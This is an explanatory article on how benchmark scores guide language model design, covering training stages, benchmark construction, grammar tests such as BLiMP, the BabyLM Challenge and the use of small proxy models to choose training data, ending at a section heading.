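# Benchmark-driven model construction: how evaluation results feed back into the design of language models

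## How a language model is built, scored and revised

A language model is a computer program that takes text and assigns a probability to each possible continuation. Chatbots and coding assistants run on such models. In benchmark-driven model construction, developers use test results to decide how to design a language model. They train a version and score it on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets them compare models. Then they change something about the training and score the next version.

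A language model learns grammar and arithmetic through training, not from rules entered by hand. Developers decide how to train it, and much of the evidence they use comes from benchmark scores.

### Prediction, loss and the three stages

Before training, developers split the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the training program computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the token that comes next. If the text reads "The keys to the cabinet" and the next token is "are", a model that gave "are" a probability of 0.5 incurs a penalty of 1 bit, while a model that gave it 0.01 incurs about 6.6 bits. The training loss is the average penalty over the text.

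A language model's output depends on its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit of the network affects the next. A large model has billions of them. Gradient descent calculates, for every weight at once, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, then changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. This repeated adjustment is the inner optimisation. A model comes to prefer "are" to "is" after "keys" because weights that produce this preference give a lower loss on ordinary English. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, contrasts this process with conventional software engineering, where people write the instructions by hand.

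Language models are trained in stages, each on a different mix of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the stages for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit that publishes its training data and code along with its models. The first and longest stage, pretraining, used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, about three quarters of them from web pages. Midtraining followed on 100 billion tokens, less than 2% of the pretraining volume. It combined the best of the pretraining text with mathematics and code problems, questions with answers, and instructions. A further short stage taught the models to handle long documents.

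*Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that "midtraining" has no standard definition and uses the term for any phase between pretraining and posttraining, usually one with more specialised data than pretraining.

Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant or a reasoning model. Developers fine-tune it on example answers, and often on pairs of better and worse answers. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a checking program or a rater scores them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. For the larger Olmo 3 model, which has 32 billion weights, the stages before post-training took about 47 days, and post-training took about 9.

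Throughout training, the software saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model as it is at that point. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, published in November 2026, announces five small models and 1,707 checkpoints, saved every 1,000 steps for most of the training. Developers can score any of these checkpoints.

### What a benchmark consists of

Moritz Hardt, in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, reduces benchmarking to a simple recipe: split the data in two, let builders do anything they like with the training half, and rank their models on the test half. Builders of language models now mostly bring their own training text, so only the test remains from the recipe.

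A test has a set of items, typically questions with reference answers, and the number of items varies widely. *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (Ni, Chen and colleagues, 2025) catalogues 283 benchmarks, including MT-Bench, with 80 conversations, and GLUE, a collection of English comprehension tasks with 415,354 items. Tests also differ in answer format. The model may have to pick a letter or write free text, or it may give no answer while the evaluator reads off the probability it assigns to a given one.

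The scoring rule turns each response into a number. It may check whether a short factual answer exactly matches the reference, or whether a program passes its tests. MT-Bench uses another language model to grade the conversations. When the evaluator works from probabilities, a common measure is bits per byte, where lower is better. It is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the reference answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes.

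The last step is to aggregate the scores, usually by averaging over items and then over several benchmarks. The average can hide large differences between benchmarks. On three mathematics benchmarks, Ettinger and colleagues give the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 base model an average of 61.9 and a rival, Qwen 2.5 32B, 64.7. Qwen's lead comes entirely from one benchmark, where it is almost 13 points ahead. The two models are level on another, and Olmo is 5 points ahead on the third.

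The same model can also get different scores on the same items when different teams test it. Ai2 introduced a standard for benchmark settings in 2024 because papers were testing the same models on the same benchmarks with different prompts and task formats, which made many rankings impossible to reproduce. Ai2's current evaluation software, described in *olmo-eval* (2026), treats a benchmark with three solved examples in the prompt and the same benchmark with none as separate variants. A score therefore depends on the items, format, scoring rule and averaging method together.

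### Two nested optimisations

Write d for a design, meaning everything developers settle about how to train a model. Write w for the weights, L for the training loss and B for the benchmark score. Training under design d looks for the weights with the lowest loss:

w(d) = arg min over w of L(w, d)

Developers look for the design whose trained model scores highest:

d* = arg max over d of B(w(d))

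The second line is the outer optimisation. It contains the first, because evaluating B for a design requires first training a model under that design, or under a stand-in that takes less compute. B does not appear in the first line. Gradient descent lowers the loss without using the score, so the benchmark affects the weights only through d.

Both lines are idealised. In practice, training ends when the budget runs out, so w(d) is whatever weights the run has reached by then. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* about their own version of the formula, in which d is only the proportions of the text sources and the outer goal is a low loss on held-out text. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) extends the outer line to all three training stages and chooses them jointly by task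 performance after the last stage. In that formulation, a score taken after pretraining is only a proxy for the score after the last stage. Chemla and Nefdt (2024), in *No Such Thing as a General Learner*, call the combination of training and selection a dual optimisation.

The design d includes the training text and its proportions, the architecture (the arrangement of the network's layers), and the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate, which governs how far the weights move at each step). It also includes the tasks and rewards of the later stages and the choice of checkpoint. Olmo 3's architecture, for example, limits each token to a window of 4,096 tokens in three of every four layers. Ettinger and colleagues compared four learning rates for the first step of the larger model's post-training. They also ran that model's midtraining twice in parallel, then merged and scored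 the results before deciding which checkpoint to carry forward.

Ai2 described its own development loop in June 2026, when it released the olmo-eval software. After every change to data, architecture or hyperparameters, and after every increase in scale, its developers set up the benchmarks again, run them on the new checkpoint and record the results. If a change helped in a small experiment, they check whether it still helps in the full training run. For example, a team might add mathematical web pages to a small model's training text and change nothing else. It would then train the model again, and the software would report the new scores with their margins of error, next to the old checkpoint's answers to the same questions. If mathematics improved and nothing else got worse, the team would probably keep the pages and try them at the next model size. In this account, people decide which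 change to try next, not the software.

The team that made the change reads the scores first. Managers read them before a release; the *International AI Safety Report* describes developers alternating between post-training and tests until the results meet their specifications. Customers and other researchers read them afterwards. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) traces benchmarks of this kind back to a tool for funding decisions and finds that they have since become the dominant way to evaluate machine learning models. Researchers now justify a new algorithm largely by showing that it beats the best previous score.

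### Why developers search by trial

Gradient descent works on weights because one calculation gives the slope of the loss with respect to each one. The corresponding slope for a design would show how the final score changes when developers use a little more of one text or raise one setting slightly. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) calls this slope a metagradient and explains why it is hard to obtain and use.

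The first obstacle is memory, because calculating a slope through a computation requires keeping its intermediate results, and here the computation is an entire training run. Keeping them all would take terabytes even for a toy model that recognises handwritten digits. Engstrom and colleagues avoid this by saving a few states of the run and replaying training to recover the rest. For a run of T steps, their method stores on the order of k log_k(T) states, where k is a number the user picks, and runs the training 1 + log_k(T) times. With 1,000 steps and k = 10, that means roughly 30 stored states and four runs, which is practical. They report exact metagradients for models with billions of weights over thousands of steps.

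Having the slope is not enough, though. With standard training routines, Engstrom and colleagues often got infinite slopes, and they had to redesign the routines so that the score responded smoothly to changes in the design. Many design choices also come in whole steps. For example, a document is either in the training text or out of it, and a network has 32 layers or 33. Researchers have made some of these choices continuous, such as by giving a document a fractional weight, but the older methods for doing this, including those for architectures, did not scale beyond fairly small settings. The score must also be differentiable, and exact-match accuracy is not. A tiny change in the weights usually alters no answers, so the slope is zero until an answer flips and the score jumps.

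Gradients are starting to work for designs that consist of weights on training data. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) gives each training example an adjustable weight and uses metagradients to tune the weights for low loss on a small, trusted target set. The paper calls the full outer problem computationally infeasible and approximates it by calculating gradients through segments of the training run and learning the weights on smaller models for use in larger ones. The main tests are on reward models, which score answers by how well people would like them. With a model of half a billion parameters, the method cut the loss on unseen science, mathematics and coding comparisons by 15% relative to training with equal weights. *FastMix* (2026) applies gradients to the proportions of whole text sources.

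Developers can therefore use gradients for some of the outer search, but both methods tune continuous quantities against a differentiable target. They do not choose an architecture, and they cannot directly optimize an exact-match score. For the design as a whole, developers still usually do what Engstrom and colleagues describe, which is to try a small set of standard options and keep whichever gives the best model.

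Testing every combination of design choices quickly becomes expensive. Ten yes-or-no decisions make 1,024 possible designs. Ettinger and colleagues put one pass through the recipe for their larger model at about 56 days on 1,024 graphics processors, or $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour. Training all 1,024 designs at that size would cost about $2.8 billion and, one after another on the same cluster, take more than 150 years. Developers therefore test only a few designs, mostly on proxy models, which are small, cheap models that stand in for the large one. The Olmo team worked out its recipe on models of 7 billion weights or fewer before applying it to the one with 32 billion.

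### Indirect control and its three degrees

Developers control a language model's behaviour indirectly, by altering the process that produces its weights and keeping the alterations that score well. In a grammar checker, a programmer can enforce agreement by writing a rule that a plural subject takes a plural verb. Anyone can read that rule, and deleting it removes the behaviour. A developer who wants a language model to get agreement right can't write such a rule, and instead changes the design, retrains the model, and checks the score. The developer can do this without knowing which weights produce the ability. However, a change kept for its agreement score may also have altered much of the behaviour that the benchmark doesn't test, and the developer would not find out from the score.

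How much a benchmark constrains a model's weights depends on where in the process developers use the score. It constrains them least when developers train several variants and keep the best, because the benchmark then plays no part in training any single variant. Choosing among four finished models conveys at most two bits of information about the benchmark, and twenty such choices in a row convey at most forty, which is very little for a model with billions of weights.

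Developers have more control when they choose training text by its predicted effect on scores. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues trained many tiny models on different mixtures of sources, scored each one, fitted equations that predict scores from the mixture, and solved for the best mixture. The scores therefore helped determine the makeup of almost six trillion tokens, although the text itself was web pages, papers and code that other people had written for other purposes.

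The most direct way to raise a benchmark score is to train on tasks that resemble the benchmark, such as word problems with worked solutions when the benchmark tests mathematics. Lowering the loss then comes close to raising the score, so gradient descent can raise the score during training, even though it is hard to apply to the outer search over model designs. Ettinger and colleagues kept task data out of pretraining partly because it changes evaluation results so much that it can obscure the effect of every other data source under test.

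These methods overlap. For example, a procedure that selects web pages by their effect on exam scores may well select pages full of exam questions. Training on the benchmark's own test questions is more direct than any of these methods, but it raises the score without showing that the model can answer other questions. Developers try to prevent this by removing the test questions from the training text, which is called decontamination.

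## How grammar benchmarks change training text and architecture

Researchers can use grammar tests to follow the whole feedback cycle, from a low score to a changed design and a new score. Each test isolates a single construction. Models with around 100 million weights already do fairly well on most of the tests, so a small research group can train such a model from scratch many times.

### How BLiMP scores a pair of sentences

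The most widely used of these tests is BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019). A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one respect, one grammatical and one not, such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". BLiMP has 67 types of pair, with 1,000 pairs of each, covering 12 phenomena, including subject-verb agreement, the reference of words like "herself", and the places in a sentence from which a question word can't move.

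Linguists wrote a template for each type, and a program filled the templates from a vocabulary of over 3,000 words. The resulting sentences are sometimes odd ("Sam ran around some glaciers"), but both sentences in a pair are equally odd, so they should still differ only in grammar. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) objects that the templates often yield implausible sentences with little structural variety.

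To score a pair, the evaluator computes the probability that the model assigns to each whole sentence. The pair counts as correct if the grammatical sentence has the higher probability. Take the two sentences about Tim, with invented numbers. Suppose the model gives "The" a probability of 0.05 and "cats" after it 0.001. Next it gives "annoy" 0.0004 and "annoys" 0.00005. Finally it gives "Tim" 0.0002 after "annoy" and 0.0003 after "annoys". The probability of each sentence is the product:

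The cats annoy Tim: 0.05 × 0.001 × 0.0004 × 0.0002 = 4.0 × 10⁻¹²

The cats annoys Tim: 0.05 × 0.001 × 0.00005 × 0.0003 = 7.5 × 10⁻¹³

The grammatical sentence is about five times as probable as the ungrammatical one, so the model is scored as correct, as it would be for a margin of 1%. The last word also affects the result. At the verb, "annoy" is eight times as probable as "annoys", but "Tim" reduces the ratio to about five. If "Tim" were ten times as probable after "annoys" as after "annoy", the model would be scored as wrong even though it gave the correct verb a higher probability. Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues saw signs of this in one of their four models, although comparing whole sentences and comparing only the critical word gave similar results overall.

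A model that guesses scores 50%, so a score far below that means the model consistently picks the ungrammatical sentence. Individual human raters agreed with BLiMP's labels 88.6% of the time, and the best model of 2019, a version of GPT-2 with 774 million weights, scored 81.5%. That model was within about two points of the raters on grammatical agreement and 14 points behind on question-word movement. From the learning curves of two other models, Warstadt and colleagues estimated that those models would need well over 10²⁰ tokens to match people on the hardest phenomena, millions of times more text than developers train on today.

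### Adding the missing sentences

In April 2026, Renduchintala and Bhatia tried a remedy that needed far fewer resources in *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*. They trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights, making 20 passes over 100 million tokens of web pages. The model scored 74.8% on BLiMP overall but below 50% on nine of the 67 test types.

The model's lowest score was 20.9%, on only_npi_scope. English allows "ever" only in certain contexts, such as after a negation or after "only". "Only those doctors who Karla respects ever conceal many snakes" is grammatical because "only" applies to the doctors. "Those doctors who only Karla respects ever conceal many snakes" is ungrammatical because "only" applies to Karla. The model preferred the ungrammatical version about four times out of five.

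Training on more web pages did not reliably help. With 10 billion tokens instead of 100 million, the same kind of model rose to 57.8% on only_npi_scope, but scores on two of the other weak types hardly changed. On one of them, principle_A_reconstruction, the score rose early in training and then declined.

Renduchintala and Bhatia suspected that some constructions were too rare in web text. Counting a construction in a large corpus is difficult, so they tested the idea by adding examples. For each of the nine types, they had a larger language model, GPT-OSS 120B, write documents in many genres. They gave it a template for the construction and some common words to use, and asked it to include a sentence that fitted the template without mentioning grammar. For each construction, they then replaced 1 million of the 100 million training tokens with these documents and trained a new GPT-2 from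 scratch with the same settings. Most of each document was ordinary prose, so the million tokens contained only about 3,000 target sentences.

They also trained a control model with random synthetic text in place of the targeted documents, and further models with a tenth and a hundredth as much targeted text. The table shows the percentage of pairs each model got right.

| BLiMP type | Web text only | 1% random synthetic | 0.01% targeted | 0.1% targeted | 1% targeted |
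|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| only_npi_scope | 20.9 | 17.0 | 41.9 | 31.0 | 69.4 |
| existential_there_quantifiers_2 | 23.4 | 12.6 | 13.2 | 25.2 | 51.8 |
| wh_vs_that_with_gap_long_distance | 23.8 | 24.6 | 26.4 | 28.6 | 41.2 |
| matrix_question_npi_licensor_present | 30.8 | 25.2 | 38.1 | 35.1 | 44.2 |
| principle_A_reconstruction | 37.2 | 44.7 | 72.3 | 71.3 | 78.9 |
| sentential_subject_island | 40.4 | 31.3 | 40.5 | 43.9 | 52.2 |
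| left_branch_island_echo_question | 45.3 | 44.6 | 49.3 | 52.5 | 63.2 |
| coordinate_structure_constraint_complex_left_branch | 46.5 | 40.7 | 52.7 | 59.3 | 62.4 |
| principle_A_c_command | 49.0 | 50.4 | 46.1 | 49.6 | 46.0 |

At the full dose, eight of the nine types improved and principle_A_c_command did not. Only four of those eight ended clearly above chance. In the other four, the model preferred the wrong sentence less often than before but still showed no clear preference for the right one. Two of these finished at about 52%, which is hard to distinguish from guessing with 1,000 pairs, and two stayed below 50%.

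The smallest dose, about 30 target sentences, raised the score on principle_A_reconstruction from 37.2% to 72.3%. Results on other types were uneven. On only_npi_scope, for example, the model with 30 target sentences did better than the one with ten times as many.

That unevenness could be partly due to chance, since Renduchintala and Bhatia report only one run for each condition. Their scores for every full-dose model on all 67 types allow a rough check. For each targeted construction, ten models were not trained on the extra examples: the original, the control, and the eight that got examples of something else. On only_npi_scope, those ten range from 17.0% to 45.4%, so a score can rise by more than 20 points without the extra examples. The targeted model's 69.4% is still well above that range. For all eight types that improved, the targeted model has the highest score of the eleven. The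 lead is small for sentential_subject_island, where a model trained on extra questions containing "ever" reached 49.5%, compared with the targeted model's 52.2%.

The additions also changed scores on constructions they did not target. A model trained with the only_npi_scope documents scored 98.4%, up from 55.1%, on a related type that contrasts "Only Bill would ever complain" with "Even Bill would ever complain". This gain may not reflect transfer between the two types, because a model trained with extra echo questions ("David would cure what snake?"), which are unrelated to "only", scored 97.1% on the same type. The echo-question model also fell from 91.4% to 74.1% on an unrelated test, preferring "the forgotten newspaper article" to "the forgot newspaper article". Overall BLiMP scores generally held steady or rose slightly, so a developer who checked only the average would have missed these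 changes.

Renduchintala and Bhatia compare their small models with Meta's Llama 3 70B, which has 70 billion weights and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens of text. Llama scores 49.6% on principle_A_reconstruction, against 78.9% for the targeted GPT-2. It also trails on only_npi_scope, with 63.8%. They conclude that the composition of the training text may matter more than its quantity for learning grammar. The comparison does show that a small model can beat a much larger one on a chosen construction with little training text. However, it favours the small models, because each win comes from a different copy of GPT-2 trained on the construction being tested. Llama scores 84.2% overall, far ahead of the original GPT-2.

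### What the gain proves

The templates in the prompts describe the same sentence patterns as the grammatical sentences in BLiMP's pairs. For principle_A_reconstruction, the template was "It's", then a word like "herself", then "who" or "that", then a subject and a verb phrase. BLiMP's pairs contrast "It's herself who Karen criticized" with "It's herself who criticized Karen". A model can get these right by learning that a name tends to follow "It's herself who", without learning the rule that "herself" has to refer to Karen as the subject of "criticized".

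This shallow explanation would account for why 30 sentences were enough. So would a more generous one, equally well: the model already knew how "herself" works and needed only a few examples of it in an unusual position. Testing the same rule in a sentence pattern that the added documents didn't contain would tell the two explanations apart.

BLiMP includes one such test. Each pair in the type wh_vs_that_with_gap_long_distance has a grammatical sentence, such as "Martin did find out what every cashier that shouldn't drink wore", and an ungrammatical version with "that" in place of "what". Another type tests the same contrast in shorter sentences, such as "Nina has learned who most men sound like". The added documents raised the score on the long version from 23.8% to 41.2%, but the improvement did not carry over to the short version, where the score went from 52.2% to 51.9%.

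The extra text failed to teach only principle_A_c_command, where the model must choose between "A lot of actresses that thought about Alice healed themselves" and the same sentence ending in "herself". Both sentences fit the template and differ only in whether the last word agrees with the actresses or with Alice. In the other eight types, the template's word order or one of its fixed words is enough to separate the good sentence from the bad one. Imitating the template therefore helps with every type except this one, which may explain the failure. Renduchintala and Bhatia suggest a different reason, that the pronoun is far from the actresses and close to the distracting Alice. Both reasons could be true. The larger version of GPT-2 that Warstadt and colleagues tested got this construction right every time, so the failure does not extend to all GPT-2 models.

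A lack of examples, more than the architecture, seems to have held this small model back on most of the eight types. The experiment gives much weaker evidence that the model learned the grammatical rules. Warstadt and colleagues had warned that a good score on one type does not prove human-like knowledge, and that conclusions about a grammatical concept require results from several types.

Some of these scores may also not be worth raising. On sentential_subject_island, individual raters agreed with BLiMP's label only 61% of the time. In existential_there_quantifiers_2, BLiMP labels "Each book is there disturbing Margaret" as grammatical. Filling the training text with such sentences will raise the score, but it will also make the model assign higher probability to strange English.

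Commissioning new sentences for one construction gives a developer unusually fine control, but makers of large models more often select existing web pages by their effect on many scores at once. Changing the overall source of the training text may do very little for grammar. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*, compare results from several groups and find that GPT-2 models get the same BLiMP score whether they train on 4.3 million words of conversation with children or on the same amount of Wikipedia.

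### Choosing an architecture under a word limit

Grammar scores have also shaped architecture, mainly through the BabyLM Challenge, an annual contest that began in 2023. Entrants train a language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track, and the organisers compare all entries on the same tests. In *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) explain that the limit reflects how much language children hear, between 2 and 7 million words a year. Because entrants can't add more text, they have to improve their models in other ways, such as by rearranging the layers or changing the prediction task.

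The first contest drew 162 models from 31 participants. BLiMP and a supplement with pairs about questions and dialogue made up half the total score. Another 30% came from language-understanding tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence paraphrases another. The last 20% came from MSGS, which measures the kind of generalisation a model tends to make. In one task, the evaluator fine-tunes the model to label "The big dog barked" as 1 and "A dog barked" as 0. The labels fit both a surface rule, whether the sentence contains "the", and a linguistic rule, whether it contains an adjective. The evaluator then tries "A big dog barked" to see which rule the model learned. Scores run from −1, for always following the surface rule, to 1, for always following the linguistic one.

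ELC-BERT won both text-only tracks, with total scores of 0.74 and 0.66. The organisers' best baseline models scored 0.60 and 0.50, and Llama 2, which has 70 billion weights and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, scored 0.71. Like other BERT models, ELC-BERT learns by filling in hidden words from the words on both sides. In a standard BERT network, each layer receives the sum of the previous layer's input and output. ELC-BERT instead gives each layer a weighted sum of the outputs of all earlier layers, so a late layer can draw directly on an early one.

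The way the organisers combined the scores mattered a good deal to this result. In the larger track, the runner-up, BootBERT, beat ELC-BERT by one point on both BLiMP (0.86 against 0.85) and the language-understanding tasks. ELC-BERT scored higher on MSGS (0.47 against 0.28) and on the BLiMP supplement. The organisers had kept both of these tests secret until two weeks before the deadline so that entrants could not tune their models to them. MSGS had a weight of 20%, so the gap on that test alone accounts for almost all of the four-point difference in the totals. The organisers chose the weights heuristically, but they say that the winners stayed the same under a wide range of reasonable alternatives.

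How much the new wiring contributed is harder to determine. Both ELC-BERT and BootBERT build on an earlier design, LTG-BERT, which combines several refinements of the standard network, and their developers' own comparisons suggest that much of their success comes from that design. ELC-BERT also went through its training text more than 450 times in the larger track and more than 2,000 times in the smaller one. In total, it processed about as many training samples as the original BERT, whose training text was over 30 times as large. Ranking finished models can't separate the effect of the architecture from that of the repetition.

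The most popular approach in the 2023 contest was curriculum learning, which means presenting the training text in order of difficulty, usually from easy to hard. Thirteen teams tried it, but it seldom produced consistent gains.

GPT-BERT, which also starts from LTG-BERT, won both text-only tracks in 2024. *BabyLM's First Constructions* (2025) reports that entrants submitted 18 models to the larger track and 32 to the smaller that year. A GPT model predicts each word from the words before it and produces the prediction at the position just before that word. A BERT model normally produces its prediction at the hidden word's own position. GPT-BERT moves the BERT prediction one position to the left, so that both tasks use the same output positions and one network can train on both.

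Among the models that Bazin and colleagues reviewed, GPT-BERT has the highest BLiMP scores, 81% when trained on 10 million words and 86% on 100 million. A plain GPT-2 trained on 100 million words of the BabyLM corpus reached 75%. The two models differ in training text as well as architecture, because GPT-BERT's developers drew two thirds of their text from outside the BabyLM corpus.

For 2025 the organisers counted repeated passes over the text for the first time and allowed about ten, partly because hundreds of passes favoured groups with more computing power. They also retrained GPT-BERT, the previous year's winner, under the new limit as the baseline to beat. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that the winner on language tasks in the 10-million-word track was AMLM-Hard-Decay, which concentrates on hiding the words that the model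 predicts least accurately. It averaged 58.3, one point above the best GPT-BERT baseline. Simple Diffusion won the 100-million-word track with an average of 58.4, but the GPT-BERT baselines there ranged from 57.8 to 63.0, so only the smaller track produced an entry that beat the best baseline on language tasks. Both 2025 winners use the GPT-BERT architecture, according to Bazin and colleagues, so they built on the design that had won the year before.

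The same results suggest why BERT-style models keep winning. Charpentier and colleagues trained three versions of GPT-BERT for each track and tested each model twice, once reading in both directions and once only from left to right. All six scored higher when reading in both directions, by 0.6 to 5.2 points. Each model had the same weights in both tests, so part of the advantage must come from how the evaluator uses the model. A developer building a chatbot needs a model that writes from left to right, and might choose a different model based on the same results.

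The 2025 contest also had a separate prize for human-likeness, based on measures such as how well a model's predictions match people's reading times and the ages at which children learn words. AMLM-Hard-Decay scored 8.4 for human-likeness, compared with 19.8 for the plain GPT-2 baseline. The prize in the smaller track went to MoEP, a model that divides its work among specialised modules, so the human-likeness and language tests selected different architectures from the same entries. MoEP scored 31.5 for human-likeness and only 53.2 on language tasks.

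For 2026 the organisers dropped the separate tracks for models that also learn from images or from conversation with a larger model. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) explains that too few teams had entered them. None of the conversation entries had beaten the models in the main track, and none of the image entries had beaten the baselines. A new track covers English, Dutch and Chinese. The contest again included a hidden test, which *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) identifies as the English part of Global PIQA, a test of everyday reasoning. In a related contest for Chinese, 18 teams reached the final stage, and *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) reports that the top two systems process text in both directions and the third from left to right.

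Researchers also test their own architectures within the BabyLM limits, and must decide which tests to trust. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) relies on BLiMP and on COMPS, which tests whether a model extends the properties of a category to its members. It treats three other BabyLM tests as supplementary because they appear noisier.

A high BLiMP score doesn't guarantee success on harder grammar. Bazin and colleagues report that a GPT-2 trained on 10 million words scores 65% on PoSH-Bench, a set of minimal pairs that test rarer constructions, and that such models barely beat chance on forming questions.

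### Lower loss without better grammar

Developers still need grammar tests because a lower training loss does not always bring better grammar. Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues found a case where it did not in *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (September 2026). They tested whether a model learns language faster if it first learns to predict something else with a rich structure. They trained GPT-2 models on piano music, protein sequences, sentences from artificial grammars, or the output of cellular automata, which are rows of cells that change step by step under a fixed rule. Random numbers served as a control. Each model then trained on the BabyLM text in English, Dutch and Chinese.

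Training first on music, the artificial grammars or the simpler of two kinds of automata gave the clearest improvements in training loss over starting from random weights, and the results held across five repetitions. The best of these models reached the ordinary model's final loss with about 60% as many tokens, even counting the tokens of music or artificial grammar. Their weights also changed less during the language stage, which suggests that the first stage had given them a better starting point.

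The scores on linguistic benchmarks barely changed. The simpler automata had the largest positive effect of any non-language data, 0.4 percentage points on tests without fine-tuning, with a 95% interval from −0.2 to 1.1. With fine-tuning, the estimate was 0.7 points, and its interval also included zero. Veitsman and colleagues thought the benefit might be concentrated in syntax, since music and grammars have nested structure, so they looked separately at BLiMP and its Dutch and Chinese counterparts. None of the data types improved scores on these tests by more than two points.

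The benchmarks may be too coarse to register such small differences, but they did detect the effect of more language. Models that read English Wikipedia in the first stage gained 1.2 points without fine-tuning, with an interval from 0.6 to 1.9, and had a much lower loss than any of the others. Any effect of music on these scores is probably smaller than that gain.

A likely reason for the mismatch is that few tokens depend on a fine point of grammar, so these tokens have little effect on the average loss. A model can lower its loss by getting slightly better at predicting common words and phrases without changing its preference between "themselves" and "herself" in the sentence about the actresses. A developer who selected designs by loss would keep the piano music, even though the benchmark scores provide no good reason to.

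## Deciding on a design from small trial models

When developers of large models compare designs on small proxy models, they assume that the best design will also be best at full size. A proxy with a tenth of the weights takes about a hundredth of the compute to train. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token, and developers usually train bigger models on proportionally more text, so compute grows with the square of model size.

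Finding out how often the assumption holds requires training the large models as well, including those that developers would have rejected based on the small ones. Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) did this in *DataDecide* for a target size of 1 billion weights, using about 820,000 hours on H100 graphics processors.

### Decision accuracy

Their measure is decision accuracy, the share of design comparisons in which small models rank two options as large models do. For a choice between training corpora:

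Decision accuracy = (pairs a, b with sign(s_a − s_b) = sign(m_a − m_b)) / (all pairs)

Here s_a is the benchmark score of the small model trained on corpus a, and m_a is the score of the large one. Take four corpora with invented scores:

| Corpus | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 31.0 | 44.1 |
| B | 30.2 | 45.0 |
| C | 29.5 | 41.2 |
| D | 28.9 | 42.0 |

Four corpora make six pairs. The small and large models agree on A–C, A–D, B–C and B–D but disagree on A–B and C–D, so decision accuracy is 4/6, or 67%, compared with 50% for guessing. A developer who trusted the small models would choose A and lose 0.9 points compared with B. Decision accuracy does not reflect the size of that loss. If B's large model had scored 52 instead of 45, decision accuracy would still be 67%, but choosing A would lose almost 8 points.

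Magnusson and colleagues used 25 corpora. Some were well-known public collections of web text, and others were altered versions of these, such as one without its code or one with only the pages that a quality filter rated highest. On each corpus, they trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion weights, with 100 tokens per weight. They trained each size three times, with different random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the text. They scored the resulting 1,050 models on ten multiple-choice tests.

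Scores from models with 150 million weights correctly predicted which of two corpora would be better for models with 1 billion weights in about 80% of comparisons. The small models took about 2% as much compute to train. The 25 corpora form 300 pairs, so about 60 predictions were wrong. Some of these errors were probably between corpora that were nearly tied. Scores at 1 billion weights had a standard deviation of up to 2 points between seeds, so even the larger models can't reliably rank corpora with similar scores.

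Results also varied greatly from test to test. Tiny models already ranked the corpora well on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, only unfinished checkpoints of the 1-billion-weight models themselves ranked the corpora better than a trivial guess would.

The experiment only includes models with up to 1 billion weights, so it doesn't show how well results at that size predict results at 32 billion, a jump closer to the one that developers of large models have to make.

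### Signal and noise

A test is useful for choosing between designs if it separates the models by more than its scores fluctuate. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, turned this into two quantities that a developer can calculate from small models alone. Signal is the largest gap between any two models in a group, divided by the group's mean score:

Signal = max over j, k of |m_j − m_k| / m̄

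Noise is the relative standard deviation of one model's scores over its last n checkpoints:

Noise = √( Σ (m_i − m̄)² / (n − 1) ) / m̄

Suppose 25 small models score between 30 and 36 on a test, with a mean of 33. The signal is 6/33, or 0.18. If the scores of a typical model's last few checkpoints have a mean of 33 and a standard deviation of 0.6, the noise is 0.6/33, or 0.018, and the signal-to-noise ratio is 10.

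Neither quantity predicted decision accuracy well by itself, but their ratio accounted for a little under two thirds of the variation in decision accuracy between benchmarks (R² = 0.626). HellaSwag and ARC Challenge show why both parts matter. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of a short text, scores barely move from one checkpoint to the next, but the models also score close together. Scores on ARC Challenge, a harder set of science questions, differ more between models but are much noisier. One model with 1 billion weights ranged over 1.7 points on it during its last 30 checkpoints, so a one-point rise after a developer changes the corpus may only reflect when training stopped.

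Developers can easily estimate noise from checkpoints, since training produces them anyway, but they want to know how much the score would change if they ran the whole training again. To check whether checkpoint noise reflects that variation, Heineman and colleagues trained 20 more models, ten with different starting weights and ten with the text in a different order. Across benchmarks, the noise in the last checkpoints closely tracked the variation between these runs (R² of 0.82 and 0.86).

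Developers can also use these measures to improve a test. Averaging the scores of the last few checkpoints, for both small and large models, raised decision accuracy on a 30-task average from 68.9% to 71.3%. Removing questions sometimes helped too. On MMLU, a large collection of exam questions divided by subject, using only the 16 subjects with the best signal-to-noise ratios raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points. Labelling errors may explain part of this gain, since ten of the 20 subjects in which other researchers had found the most errors were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios.

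### When small models fail the whole test

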